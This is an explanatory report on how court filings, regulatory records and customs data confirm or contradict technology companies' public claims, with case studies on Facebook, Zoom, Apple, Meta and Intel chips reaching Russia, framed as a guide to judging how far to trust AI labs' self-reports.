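# How often official records contradict technology companies' public claims, and what that implies for trusting AI labs

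## What does it mean to check a company's claim against an official record?

Technology companies often make claims that the public cannot verify directly, such as who can read customers' data, where a product's parts come from, or what caused an accident. Most of these claims are never checked by anyone outside the company. Some are, because courts, customs services and regulators collect documents for their own purposes and make some of them public. An official record is a document that one of these bodies makes or holds, including filings that companies must submit by law. Journalists, researchers and lawyers compare these records with what companies have said. They sometimes find that a claim was wrong, sometimes that it was right, and often that the records do not settle the matter.

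The same comparison is relevant to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs publish their own accounts of how they test their systems and what has gone wrong with them, and few outsiders can repeat the work. Records on older technology companies go back further, so their history offers one way to judge how far to trust what a company says about itself.

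### Claims, commitments and incident disclosures

Suppose a fitness watch company says on its website, "We never share heart-rate data with advertisers." This is a public claim, a statement of fact that is true or false on the day the company makes it. A contract under which the company was sending heart-rate data to an advertising network on that day would contradict it.

The firm also announces that it will stop buying batteries from a certain supplier by the end of 2025. This is a commitment, and on the day of the announcement, little besides evidence that the managers never meant to keep it could show it to be false. The firm breaks the promise if it receives a crate of the supplier's batteries in March 2026. Changing the date or dropping the promise before the deadline is not quite the same as breaking it. Political fact-checkers similarly separate promises from statements of fact. PolitiFact,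 a US fact-checking site, has scored each president's campaign promises as delivered or broken since 2009, according to the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025), and it rates statements of fact on a different scale. The law draws the line less sharply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, notes in its policy statement on deception that failing to perform services promised under a warranty or contract can also be deceptive.

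Suppose thieves break into a company's servers, and the company tells customers that they copied 40,000 names and email addresses but no health data. An incident disclosure like this makes factual claims, but the company makes them early and under pressure, when it may not know much, even though it knows more than anyone else. An investigator's later reconstruction can contradict the number, the date or the cause. The contradiction is worse for the company if its staff already had the right number when it published the wrong one. Omissions matter more in these disclosures than in other claims because customers rely on the notice to decide what to do.

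### A false claim and a lie

A false claim need not be a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending the listener to believe it. A spokesperson who repeats in good faith what the engineers reported may therefore say something false without lying. People can also deceive with true statements, which some philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary, who had a date with Valentino the night before, answers truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks.

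Official records usually establish what happened, and only occasionally what anyone believed. A false statement from a company may not be a lie, because the employee who drafted it may never have spoken to the employee who knew the facts. Even a legal ruling of deception leaves open whether the company lied. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) describes a deceptive practice as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, where "material" means likely to affect what the consumer does. The company's intent is not part of that test. To show a lie, a checker needs further evidence, typically an internal message proving that the speaker knew the claim was false.

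### Where the records are and who can read them

Most filings in U.S. federal courts are on PACER, an online service open to everyone. PACER charges ten cents a page and waives quarterly bills of up to $30. On January 1, 2027, the price will rise to twelve cents a page and the waiver limit to $40, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *Electronic Public Access Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026). Visitors to a court clerk's office can read the same files free. The RECAP Archive offers free unofficial copies, and state courts vary in what they put online, according to the Association of Foreign Press Correspondents' *A Comprehensive Guide for Journalists on Accessing Courts and Court Records*.

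A lawsuit produces far more documents than appear on the docket, the court's public list of filings. Before trial, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the press has no right to discovery material that isn't filed with the court. A judge can also forbid the parties to disclose it. An internal email typically becomes public because a lawyer attaches it to a motion or a judge admits it at trial. Exhibits that a judge admits become part of the public record, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *A Journalist's Guide to the Federal Courts*. Judges may also seal filings, for instance to protect trade secrets. The request to seal generally stays visible on the docket, and news organizations sometimes oppose it, which is one way sealed exhibits become public.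 The great majority of civil cases end before trial, so much of what discovery turns up stays private.

Customs services keep a different kind of record, the manifest, in which a carrier lists everything aboard a ship. Goods that travel by sea also have a bill of lading, a shipping document that names the sender, the receiver and the goods. The U.S. Code makes parts of the manifest public, including the importer, the foreign shipper, the general character of the cargo, its weight, the ports and the country of origin. Accredited journalists may examine manifests and publish information from the cargo declarations of arriving ships. Other people can buy a daily compilation with 22 fields per entry, under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*. Trade-data companies such as Panjiva and Import Genius often use this information,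 International Trade Today reported.

The customs data have a large gap because an importer can have its own name and its suppliers' names withheld. Each request lasts two years, can be renewed, and doesn't require the importer to show that publication would harm it. The battery supplier's absence from the data therefore proves very little. Even less information is available on exports, because the rule bars journalists from copying the foreign buyer's name. Reading the data takes some skill even when the names are included.

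Regulators hold the widest range of records: financial reports, crash reports, breach notices, permits, inspection reports, complaints and orders. Companies write many of these themselves, which makes them less independent than a carrier's shipping document. But a false statement in a mandatory filing can bring legal penalties, so when a filing and a press release differ, the filing is usually more credible. Agencies often don't disclose their own findings at first. The FTC generally keeps its investigations secret until it files a complaint, so a company with no known investigation may still be under one. The agency can also order a company to answer specific questions in writing, and may publish parts of the answers. Once a case is public, outsiders can follow it closely. The FTC's litigation status report (2026) gives the date of each step, from the complaint through the answer and the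 hearing to the judge's order.

### How much each record proves

A workable order, from weakest to strongest, runs: allegation, settlement without admission, sworn testimony, internal document in evidence, admitted statement of facts, finding.

An allegation is what a complaint or an indictment says happened, before any court or agency has decided whether it did. The bar for making one in a civil suit is low. Under the federal rule on court papers, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual statements have evidence behind them or, if the complaint marks them as still needing it, that they "will likely have evidentiary support" after further investigation. Usually nobody has to swear that the statements are true. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. An agency has usually investigated before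 it sues, so its complaint merits more attention than a private plaintiff's, but a judge has not yet weighed the evidence or heard the company's answer in either case.

A complaint alone doesn't contradict a company's claim, because it shows only that somebody disputes the claim and proposes to prove it. If the complaint quotes an internal email, the email is the evidence, and the checker has to find it and read the rest of it. A judge may dismiss a case because the plaintiff has no standing to sue, or because the law offers no remedy for what the complaint describes, as U.S. Courts explains. Such a dismissal doesn't settle the facts, so it doesn't prove that the company was honest.

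Many cases end in a settlement without admission, in which the company accepts an order or a payment and neither admits nor denies the allegations. Trials are slow, expensive and risky, so even innocent companies have reasons to settle, though guilty ones have more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, acknowledges that settling gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact. From 1972, the SEC refused to settle cases in which it imposed a sanction unless the defendant promised not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) ended that policy in May 2026, and the agency will not enforce existing promises. Most other federal agencies never asked for them. We can therefore infer little from a company's silence after an older SEC settlement, which the agreement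 required, or from its denial after a newer one, which carries no penalty.

Sworn testimony is stronger evidence, because lying under oath is a crime and lawyers for both sides can question the witness. But it still depends on one person's memory, and sometimes that person holds a grudge. An internal document that a party has put in evidence is usually stronger still, because an employee wrote it at the time, for colleagues, without expecting a lawsuit. It is also the best guide to what the company knew. However, lawyers pick the most damaging emails from a very large number, and the author may have been a junior employee who had misunderstood the project.

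In an admitted statement of facts, a company concedes what happened, often as part of a guilty plea. Lawyers on both sides negotiate the wording, so the statement may leave out part of the story, but the company can hardly dispute what it includes. A finding is what a judge, jury or agency decides after weighing the evidence. It comes last in the order because both sides have presented their case, but it still isn't certain. A civil jury only has to think the plaintiff's case is more likely true than not, while a criminal jury must be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. At the FTC, an administrative judge's findings can be appealed to the full commission and then to a federal court, so a checker should look for the latest decision.

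The order is a rule of thumb. A reader can learn more from a plain email by the head of engineering than from a vague admission whose wording two legal teams negotiated for months.

### The check, step by step

The watchmaker's sentence about heart-rate data can serve as the example.

1. Fix the exact words and the date, if possible from an archived copy of the page. "Never share" is a broader claim than "do not sell." PolitiFact asks of each statement whether it is precise, whether it contains softening words, and what came before and after it.
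2. Ask what the company knew at the time. A claim can be true in January and false by June, and a company can be wrong about its own systems.
3. Find a record that someone made independently of the company, or that the company made for another purpose before the dispute began. A news story that repeats the press release adds nothing.
4. Match scope and period. A contract for data on Brazilian customers that ran out in 2022 does not touch a claim about American customers in 2025.
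5. Grade the result as contradicted, narrowed, confirmed or undecided.
6. Note the company's reply. It may supply context that changes the grade.

A claim is contradicted if a strong enough record shows that it was false as worded, for the same people and period. It is narrowed if it was true but covered less than an ordinary reader would have thought. For example, the watchmaker's claim would be narrowed if the company sent advertisers no heart-rate readings but did send them a "stress score" computed from those readings. A claim is confirmed if an independent record shows that it was true. Everything else is undecided, including every case that rests on an allegation or a settlement without admission, and most cases that rest on one disputed witness. For a commitment, the claim being graded is that the company kept its word.

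Fact-checkers of politicians use finer scales. WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* lists PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire." "Half True" is close to "narrowed," but none of the six means "undecided." PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, which is reasonable for a politician who chose to cite a number. But so much of the evidence about companies is out of reach that the same rule could lead a fact-checker to rate a claim false only because records are lacking.

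### From single cases to a rate

Checking one claim, however carefully, does not show how often such claims fail. Answering that question requires four terms from statistics, and speeding cars illustrate all of them.

Suppose 1,000 cars pass a school in a day and 200 of them break the speed limit. The base rate of speeding is 20 percent: the share of cases in which the thing happens, before anyone knows anything about the particular driver. Police stop ten of the 200. The detection rate, the share of violations that ever come to light, is 5 percent. Now a visitor opens the police file, finds ten drivers who were all speeding, and concludes that everybody in town speeds. This error is selection bias. The drivers are in the file because they were speeding, so the file cannot show how common speeding is. A second visitor divides the ten stops by the 1,000 cars, gets 1 percent, and is wrong by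 a factor of twenty in the other direction. If the police stop only real speeders, the arithmetic is

share caught = base rate × detection rate, or 1% = 20% × 5%.

Anyone who knows the detection rate can calculate the base rate. But the police file does not contain the detection rate, so somebody has to measure it separately, for instance with a hidden counter by the road.

Lawsuits and enforcement actions against companies exist largely because somebody already suspected a violation, so they are not a representative sample of companies' claims. Nobody knows how many false claims never led to a lawsuit. The few published estimates of how often companies mislead people have to account for both problems.

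The 1,000 cars are the reference class, the group of past cases that supplies the base rate. A different group would give a different figure, since people on an empty highway drive differently from parents outside a school. For an AI lab, the group could be all technology companies, or young and fast-growing ones, or companies whose products can kill people. We can't choose among them using statistics alone, and the choice can change the answer substantially.

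## What have courts and regulators found about assurances on privacy and safety?

Courts and agencies have tested several companies' assurances about privacy and safety. Four of the best-documented cases involve three companies: two concern Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), and the others concern Zoom and Apple. All four became well known because they reflected badly on the company, so they can't show how often such assurances are false. They are more useful for showing what kinds of claims failed, who inside the company knew, and how long the facts took to come out.

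### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2014, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, hired an academic researcher to collect data on American Facebook users. He paid about 270,000 people, through a survey company, to install an app and take a personality test. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends, so he also obtained the names, birthdates, locations and page "likes" of tens of millions of people who had never taken the test. He predicted the friends' personalities from their likes, matched the scores to voters in 11 states and passed the results to Cambridge Analytica, which used them to target political advertisements. Facebook's rules allowed the collection but barred developers from selling or transferring the data. This account comes from the SEC's (2019) complaint against Facebook, which puts the number of affected users in the United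 States at about 30 million.

The SEC objected to statements Facebook made to investors and reporters. In its annual report of January 28, 2016, Facebook warned investors that if developers were careless about security, users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed." It gave similar warnings in nine annual and quarterly reports, until March 2018. In March 2017, its communications staff told reporters, "Our investigation to date has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing."

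By then Facebook had known about the transfer for more than a year. The Guardian had reported it on December 11, 2015. A Facebook employee contacted the researcher and Cambridge Analytica the same day, and within days both confirmed that he had handed over the personality scores. The employee concluded that this broke Facebook's rules, told colleagues in several departments, and ordered both parties to delete the data. In June 2016, the researcher certified that he had also handed over much of the underlying data. More than 30 employees eventually learned of the violation, including senior managers in the legal, policy and communications groups.

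The warning to investors resembles what philosophers call paltering. It was literally true that developers might misuse data, but a reader would have concluded that no serious case had happened yet. Facebook may not have misled investors deliberately. According to the SEC, news of the transfer never reached the people mainly responsible for drafting the reports. Several employees who knew about it attended the quarterly meetings where staff were supposed to raise such issues, but nobody mentioned it. The SEC alleged only that Facebook "knew, or should have known" that the reports were misleading.

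The statement to reporters is harder to excuse, because the communications group knew the company had confirmed a violation. A month earlier, the group had answered similar questions by pointing reporters to Cambridge Analytica's own statement that it "does not use data from Facebook."

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. At the time, the SEC barred companies that settled from publicly denying its charges, so Facebook's failure to contest them is weak evidence that they were true. On the same day, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, which it had accused of violating a 2012 order by misleading users about how it handled their data (Ropes & Gray, 2019). Facebook admitted nothing in that case either, the Associated Press reported.

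Those settlements alone would leave both claims graded undecided, but Facebook had already contradicted its March 2017 statement to reporters. On March 16, 2018, after learning that The New York Times and The Guardian were about to publish new stories, it announced on its website that it had learned of the violation in 2015 and demanded deletion. Facebook's share price fell about 14 percent in the following week.

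A jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, made findings much later, in September 2026, in a lawsuit the state had filed against Facebook in 2021. The jurors judged 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its executives to be willfully deceptive, including nine about the response to Cambridge Analytica, as Hendrix reported in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (2026). A finding of willful deception goes further than the FTC's test requires. But the state failed to prove that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19, as Schuettler reported in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026). The jurors ruled on their own list of statements, so their verdict doesn't automatically turn the SEC's allegations into findings.

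News reports gave the total as 43 million violations, a number that needs some unpacking. The jury assigned 2.1 million violations, roughly the population of New Mexico, to each of 11 statements that had appeared in major news outlets. It assigned 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users, to each of 15 statements that the company had made through its own channels:

(11 × 2,100,000) + (15 × 1,386,648) = 43,899,720.

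The count of 43 million violations comes from multiplying 26 statements by the size of their audience. The state's lawyers chose which 29 statements to put before the jury, so 26 out of 29 doesn't measure how often Facebook deceives the public.

State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, for a maximum total of $219.5 billion. In October 2026, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the violations supported that maximum but reduced the penalty to $25 billion, plus 15 percent annual interest (Vanian, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico*). The judge cited evidence of what Facebook knew internally as an aggravating circumstance (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). By comparison, the SEC's $100 million penalty was less than one day of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the FTC's $5 billion penalty was about a month of it.

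Facebook's response has changed since 2019, when its general counsel, Colin Stretch, said that it had updated its disclosures and controls, and promised "a sharper turn toward privacy," according to ETCentric's *SEC Fines Facebook $100 Million Over Misuse of User Data*. At the 2026 trial, its lawyers argued that the state's evidence was outdated and that five years of searching had turned up only one other data breach. A spokesperson later accused the state of trying to distort the company's record, and Meta's chief legal officer said he was confident of winning on appeal. Most other states can no longer bring such a case because, Hendrix reported, they gave up their Cambridge Analytica claims for about $459 million as part of a larger settlement with Meta in August 2026.

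### Zoom's encryption

The video-meeting company Zoom made a short, technical claim, which is much easier to check. According to the FTC, it had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" since at least 2016. In end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices hold the keys that unscramble a conversation, so the company carrying it can't listen in. The number of bits is the length of the key, and a longer key is harder to guess.

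The FTC alleged in November 2020 that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and that its encryption was partly weaker than advertised, PYMNTS reported. The keys were the more serious problem. Attackers can't realistically break the 128-bit encryption Zoom had used by guessing, but a company that holds the key can decrypt the meetings. Customers who discussed their health or finances on Zoom had to trust the company, although its advertising implied otherwise. The FTC also accused Zoom of misleading customers about how securely it stored recorded meetings.

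Somebody at Zoom must have known where the encryption keys were, since the company built the system. It is less clear whether the people who wrote the advertisements knew, and they may also have used the term "end-to-end encrypted" loosely. When The Intercept reported in March 2020 that Zoom's video meetings were not end-to-end encrypted, the company first said it had meant encryption between Zoom's own end points. It apologized the next day and conceded that its usage differed from the commonly accepted definition.

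Zoom settled with the FTC, so the complaint remains an allegation. Zoom's apology is better evidence, and it is enough to grade the claim as contradicted, though nobody has established that the company lied. Commsrisk's *Zoom ‘Undermined’ Security of Users; Settles with FTC* noted that the FTC's charge did not cover meetings on Zoom's "Connector," which customers hosted themselves. But Zoom made the claim about its meetings in general, so that exception does little to support it.

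Zoom had made the claim for at least four years before reporters challenged it, and the FTC's complaint followed about seven months later. Before the complaint, Zoom's daily users had grown from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, as schools and offices moved online.

The FTC didn't fine Zoom, but required it to set up a security program and forbade further misrepresentations about privacy and security. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and the settlement gave customers no remedy, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks an existing order. Facebook had been under such an order since 2012, so the difference between its $5 billion penalty and Zoom's treatment has little to do with which company's claim was more false.

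Zoom replied that it had already fixed the problems. Fortune (2020) pointed out that the FTC did not say that hackers had exploited the flaws or that anyone had stolen users' account information. This is relevant to how much harm the flaws caused, but not to whether the advertisement was true.

### Apple's compliance with a court order

The Apple case is mainly about commissions, although Apple defended some of the disputed rules as protections for users. It is relevant here because the judge could compare what Apple's witnesses said under oath with what its managers had written to each other.

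Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple charged a commission of up to 30 percent on digital purchases inside apps and forbade developers to direct customers to other ways of paying. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to lift that ban. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Apple told her court on January 16, 2024 that it had complied. Developers could now apply to include a link to their own websites, but Apple would charge them 27 percent on purchases customers made within seven days of following the link. Developers also have to pay a card processor, so the link would save most of them little or nothing.

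Epic objected, and Apple's managers testified at hearings in May 2024. The judge then ordered Apple to hand over its internal documents about the decision, which led to further hearings in early 2025. The documents showed that Apple had modeled how much revenue it would lose under various responses to the order. Phil Schiller, the executive responsible for the App Store, had argued against the commission, but chief executive Tim Cook sided with the finance team. One employee had recommended the words "external website" for the warning screen that customers would see after following a link, because the words sounded scary and executives would love them.

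The documents also contradicted a vice president of finance, who had sworn that Apple did not decide on the fee until January 16, 2024. According to the documents, managers had settled the main features of the plan in July 2023. In her ruling of April 30, 2025, the judge wrote that the vice president had "outright lied under oath." She held Apple in civil contempt for willfully violating her order and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case.

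The judge made findings about both what happened and what people knew. The ruling came about 15 months after Apple's assurance, which was quick compared with the other cases, partly because the court already had authority over Apple and could demand the documents.

The judge barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases through outside links and ordered it to pay some of Epic's legal costs. Apple said it strongly disagreed but would obey the order and appeal. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding but decided that a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. It sent the case back for the judge to consider what fee, if any, Apple may charge.

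A reader of the May 2024 testimony alone, without the documents, would have had the date of the decision wrong by about six months.

### Meta and the safety of young users

Meta's assurances about children and teenagers are the hardest of the four to check. The company has said many times, in slightly different words, that it works hard to keep young people safe and is open about the difficulties. In October 2021, after former employee Frances Haugen had given internal research to The Wall Street Journal, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit before safety and well-being. No single document could confirm or refute that claim, but a checker can examine what Meta's own research showed and whether the company told the public.

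Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 about an internal survey of Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. New Mexico, which sued Meta in December 2023, cited an internal estimate from 2021 that about 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on Meta's platforms. Meta's regular public reports used a different measure, the share of views that went to content that broke its rules, which is far smaller. Both measures can be accurate, but a company can still mislead people by publishing only the smaller one.

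New Mexico's attorney general investigated Meta's platforms and then sued under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids false or misleading statements about goods and services (JURIST, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, 2026). In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety*, 2026). The jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements. It also found "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience, PBS reported.

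Meta's lawyers had argued that the company discloses the risks and tries to remove harmful material, while acknowledging that some gets through. This is a serious defense, since a company that admits its safeguards are imperfect hasn't promised perfect safety. The jurors evidently thought the admissions left out too much.

The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user on each of two counts (misrepresentation and unconscionable practices) for 37,500 users, or $375 million in all. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 teenage users a month, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). One juror told reporters that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected (Newsday, 2026), so the figure of 75,000 violations is less firm than the finding that Meta misled people.

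In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the design of Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). He also ordered changes to the platforms in New Mexico, including warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, but left autoplay and endless scrolling alone because Meta's competitors use them too (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). This second ruling is mostly about the products' effects on children, so it provides less evidence about whether Meta told the truth.

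Two other cases from 2026 often appear in the same news stories, although neither produced a finding that Meta had made false statements:

- In Los Angeles, a jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their apps and failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to one young plaintiff. Meta had appealed by July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).
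- In Oakland, California, a federal trial did turn on whether Meta had hidden or downplayed harm to minors, but it ended in August without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, as reported in Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The settlement covers 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). It is by far the largest sum in the child-safety cases, and as evidence about Meta's honesty it is weaker than New Mexico's $375 million.

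Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico rulings on child safety. It told ABC News that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would fight "claims that misrepresent the facts." Its appeals, including the one it plans in the Cambridge Analytica case, could change the findings or the penalties.

The first verdict came about four and a half years after Zuckerberg's post. Much of the research that contradicted the company's reassuring tone already existed when he wrote the post.

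### How the contradictions came out

Outside security specialists could catch Zoom's false claim without seeing its internal files, because they could examine how its software encrypted calls. The other cases depended on what employees had known or written. Reporters exposed the Cambridge Analytica transfer and whistleblowers drew attention to Meta's research, but it took subpoenas, court orders or a trial to establish what managers knew. When only the company can observe whether a claim is true, the public may wait years to find out, or may never find out.

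| Case | Claim | Best evidence against it | Time from claim to evidence | Penalty | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica | Investigation had found no wrongdoing (March 2017) | Facebook's own post of March 2018; jury findings on 26 statements in September 2026, which Meta says it will appeal | 1 year to the post, 9½ years to the verdict | $100 million (SEC), $5 billion (FTC), $25 billion (New Mexico) | Reporters and a whistleblower, then agencies' powers and a state lawsuit |
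| Zoom | "End-to-end, 256-bit encryption" (since at least 2016) | Zoom's apology of April 2020; FTC allegations, settled | About 4 years | No fine; a required security program | Reporters, then an agency's powers |
| Apple | It had complied with the injunction (January 2024) | Judge's findings of April 2025, with contempt upheld on appeal | 15 months | Ban on link commissions, partly reversed; legal costs | Internal documents that a judge ordered Apple to produce |
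| Meta and young users | It works to keep young people safe and is open about the risks (repeatedly, including 2021) | Jury finding of March 2026, which Meta says it will appeal | About 4½ years from the 2021 post | $375 million, plus $567 million for public nuisance | Whistleblowers, a state investigation and discovery |

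## What do customs and export records show that company statements did not?

When a manufacturer's goods cross a border, the carrier, a customs broker and usually two governments record the shipment, and none of them works for the manufacturer. Outsiders can therefore check claims about where products go more easily than claims about what managers knew. But a careless reader of these records can also accuse a company of something they don't prove.

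### How to read a shipping record

The daily compilation of US sea manifests has 22 fields. Many of them, such as the carrier, ship, ports, estimated arrival date and seal number, only identify the voyage and the container. The most useful fields for checking a company are the names of the shipper, the consignee (the receiver) and the "notify party," whom the carrier contacts on arrival, along with the weight and description of the goods. The list of fields in the Code of Federal Regulations includes no price or product code, and a shipper can describe a pallet of processors as "electronic parts."

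Customs declarations, which importers and exporters file with governments, are more informative. They typically give a value and a code from the Harmonized System, an international numbering scheme for traded goods. The first two digits identify a broad chapter, and further digits narrow it. For example, 85 is electrical machinery, 8542 is integrated circuits, and 8542.31 is processors and controllers. Countries share the first six digits, so a Turkish export declaration and a Russian import declaration for the same crate should have the same six-digit code. But the processor in a microwave oven and the one in a server can also have the same six-digit code.

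The United States keeps companies' declarations confidential, but data vendors sell declarations from some other countries, including Russia. ImportGenius combines US manifests with other data for its customers, according to Kanko (2023), who testified to Congress for the company. Subscribers can search by company name, though the same company may appear under several spellings.

Analysts can also compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. Suppose German exporters declare €100 million of chips bound for Kazakhstan, but Kazakh importers declare only €40 million from Germany. The missing €60 million may have gone to Russia, so investigators can use such gaps to decide which shipments to examine. The two records can also differ for innocent reasons. Goods that leave in December can arrive in January, importers usually include freight and insurance in the value,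 and the two customs services may classify the same chip differently.

The public US data mainly cover sea freight, which is their biggest limit. A rule reproduced by FindLaw exempts air, rail and truck cargo information from disclosure. Sea freight accounts for about half of the $2.7 trillion in goods that enter the country each year, according to Fortune (2022). Chips are small and valuable and usually travel by plane, so the public manifests omit most of them. A bill in Congress would make air, truck and rail import manifests public, according to CSIS's *The Manifest Modernization Act*.

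### Does Intel sell to Russia?

After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to Russia, and several chip makers, including Intel, announced that they had stopped selling there. Reuters' *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022) compared Intel's announcement with Russian customs records.

1. **Words and date.** On March 3, 2022, Intel said it had suspended all shipments to customers in Russia. This is a claim about Intel's own shipments, and it leaves open what other people do with Intel's chips.
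2. **Knowledge.** Intel knew its own orders and could ask its distributors for theirs. It could hardly know every later resale.
3. **Independent record.** Reuters bought Russian customs data from three commercial providers. Only one of them had data for 2022, so Reuters had compared a sample of that provider's older records with the other two, and they matched.
4. **Scope and period.** Reuters left out everything that arrived between February 25 and March 31, since it might have been on its way before the announcement. From April 1 to October 31, at least $457 million worth of Intel products reached Russia.
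5. **Reply.** Intel said it was taking the findings very seriously and looking into them. It added that its distributors and customers had to obey export law.

The $457 million is a weaker contradiction than it appears because of who the sellers were. One was Pixel Devices, a Hong Kong company that had shipped at least $210 million in electronics to Russia since April, including at least $50 million in Intel and AMD products. A reporter who visited its office found a small room with boxes stacked to the ceiling and no employees. Intel and AMD said Pixel Devices was not an authorized distributor. Pixel Devices said it bought from manufacturers or their resellers, so the path of any particular chip is unclear.

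A customs entry of this kind proves that a product with Intel's name on it arrived in Russia, and it names the seller, but it doesn't prove that Intel sent the product or knew about the sale. The Russian data also didn't show the exact type of chip or what happened to it after it arrived. An entry would contradict Intel's claim only if it showed that Intel, or someone acting for it, shipped goods to a Russian customer after the suspension.

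Some shipments came from the manufacturers themselves. In an earlier investigation, published in August 2022, Reuters asked Intel about more than 80 shipments that had arrived in March. Intel replied that "in certain cases" these were internal deliveries to its Russian offices, which it closed in early April. Texas Instruments reviewed its records and said that 36 of its shipments, and six by an authorized distributor, had been in transit before the invasion. Reuters counted nearly 1,300 more shipments of Texas Instruments parts by third-party sellers.

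The best grade for Intel's claim is "narrowed." No record here shows Intel selling to a Russian customer after March 3, although the phrase "in certain cases" doesn't account for every March shipment. But many people who read that Intel had suspended shipments to Russia would have wrongly assumed that its chips had mostly stopped arriving there.

The same customs data raised doubts about a US government claim. The Commerce Department told Reuters that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 percent, but Reuters found that the declared value of Russia's semiconductor imports had risen sharply since the invasion. The department said it had analyzed different data. Both claims could be right if Russia bought fewer chips but paid middlemen much more for each one.

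### The Senate investigation

Customs data alone can't show whether the chip makers did enough to prevent resale. To find out, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments in September 2023 for internal documents and for data on their exports to Russia and ten other countries through which chips might be reaching Russia.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee, released the first figures in a letter to the Commerce Department. The numbers in Blumenthal (2024) are counts of individual products, totaled across the four companies.

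| Destination | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 as a multiple of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 13,259 | 372,414 | 28 |
| Finland | 86,435,802 | 140,633,056 | 1.6 |
| Georgia | 375 | 13,014 | 35 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,936 | 1,918,771 | 991 |
| Turkey | 14,523,007 | 31,574,164 | 2.2 |

The total rose 73 percent, from about 101 million to 175 million, though the subcommittee's staff called it a "near doubling." Finland accounts for almost three quarters of the increase and Kazakhstan for under 3 percent. But Kazakhstan's figure is more suspicious, because a country that bought fewer than 2,000 of these companies' products one year is unlikely to need 1.9 million for itself the next.

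Exports to Kazakhstan fell in 2023 but were still more than 550 times their 2021 level, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff. Researchers think most of the chips that reach Russia pass through China and Hong Kong, yet the four companies' exports there fell every year from 2021 to 2023. So many chips go there legitimately that comparing yearly totals doesn't reveal the diverted ones.

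Combining the companies' figures also hides which of them was responsible. AMD's chief compliance officer said in *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry* (Scurry, 2024) that AMD's products accounted for none of the total in 18 of the 27 figures on the subcommittee's chart, one unit in two, and less than 3 percent in the other seven. If she was right, the chart is poor evidence about AMD.

In early 2024, the Commerce Department gave each of the four companies customs data and asked it to compare them with its own distribution records. All four found buyers in their distribution chains who might be diverting chips to Russia, and took steps to end sales to them. Similar data had been for sale for some time, and the staff concluded that the companies could have found these buyers earlier. AMD later ran a special report in commercial risk software and found 11 more.

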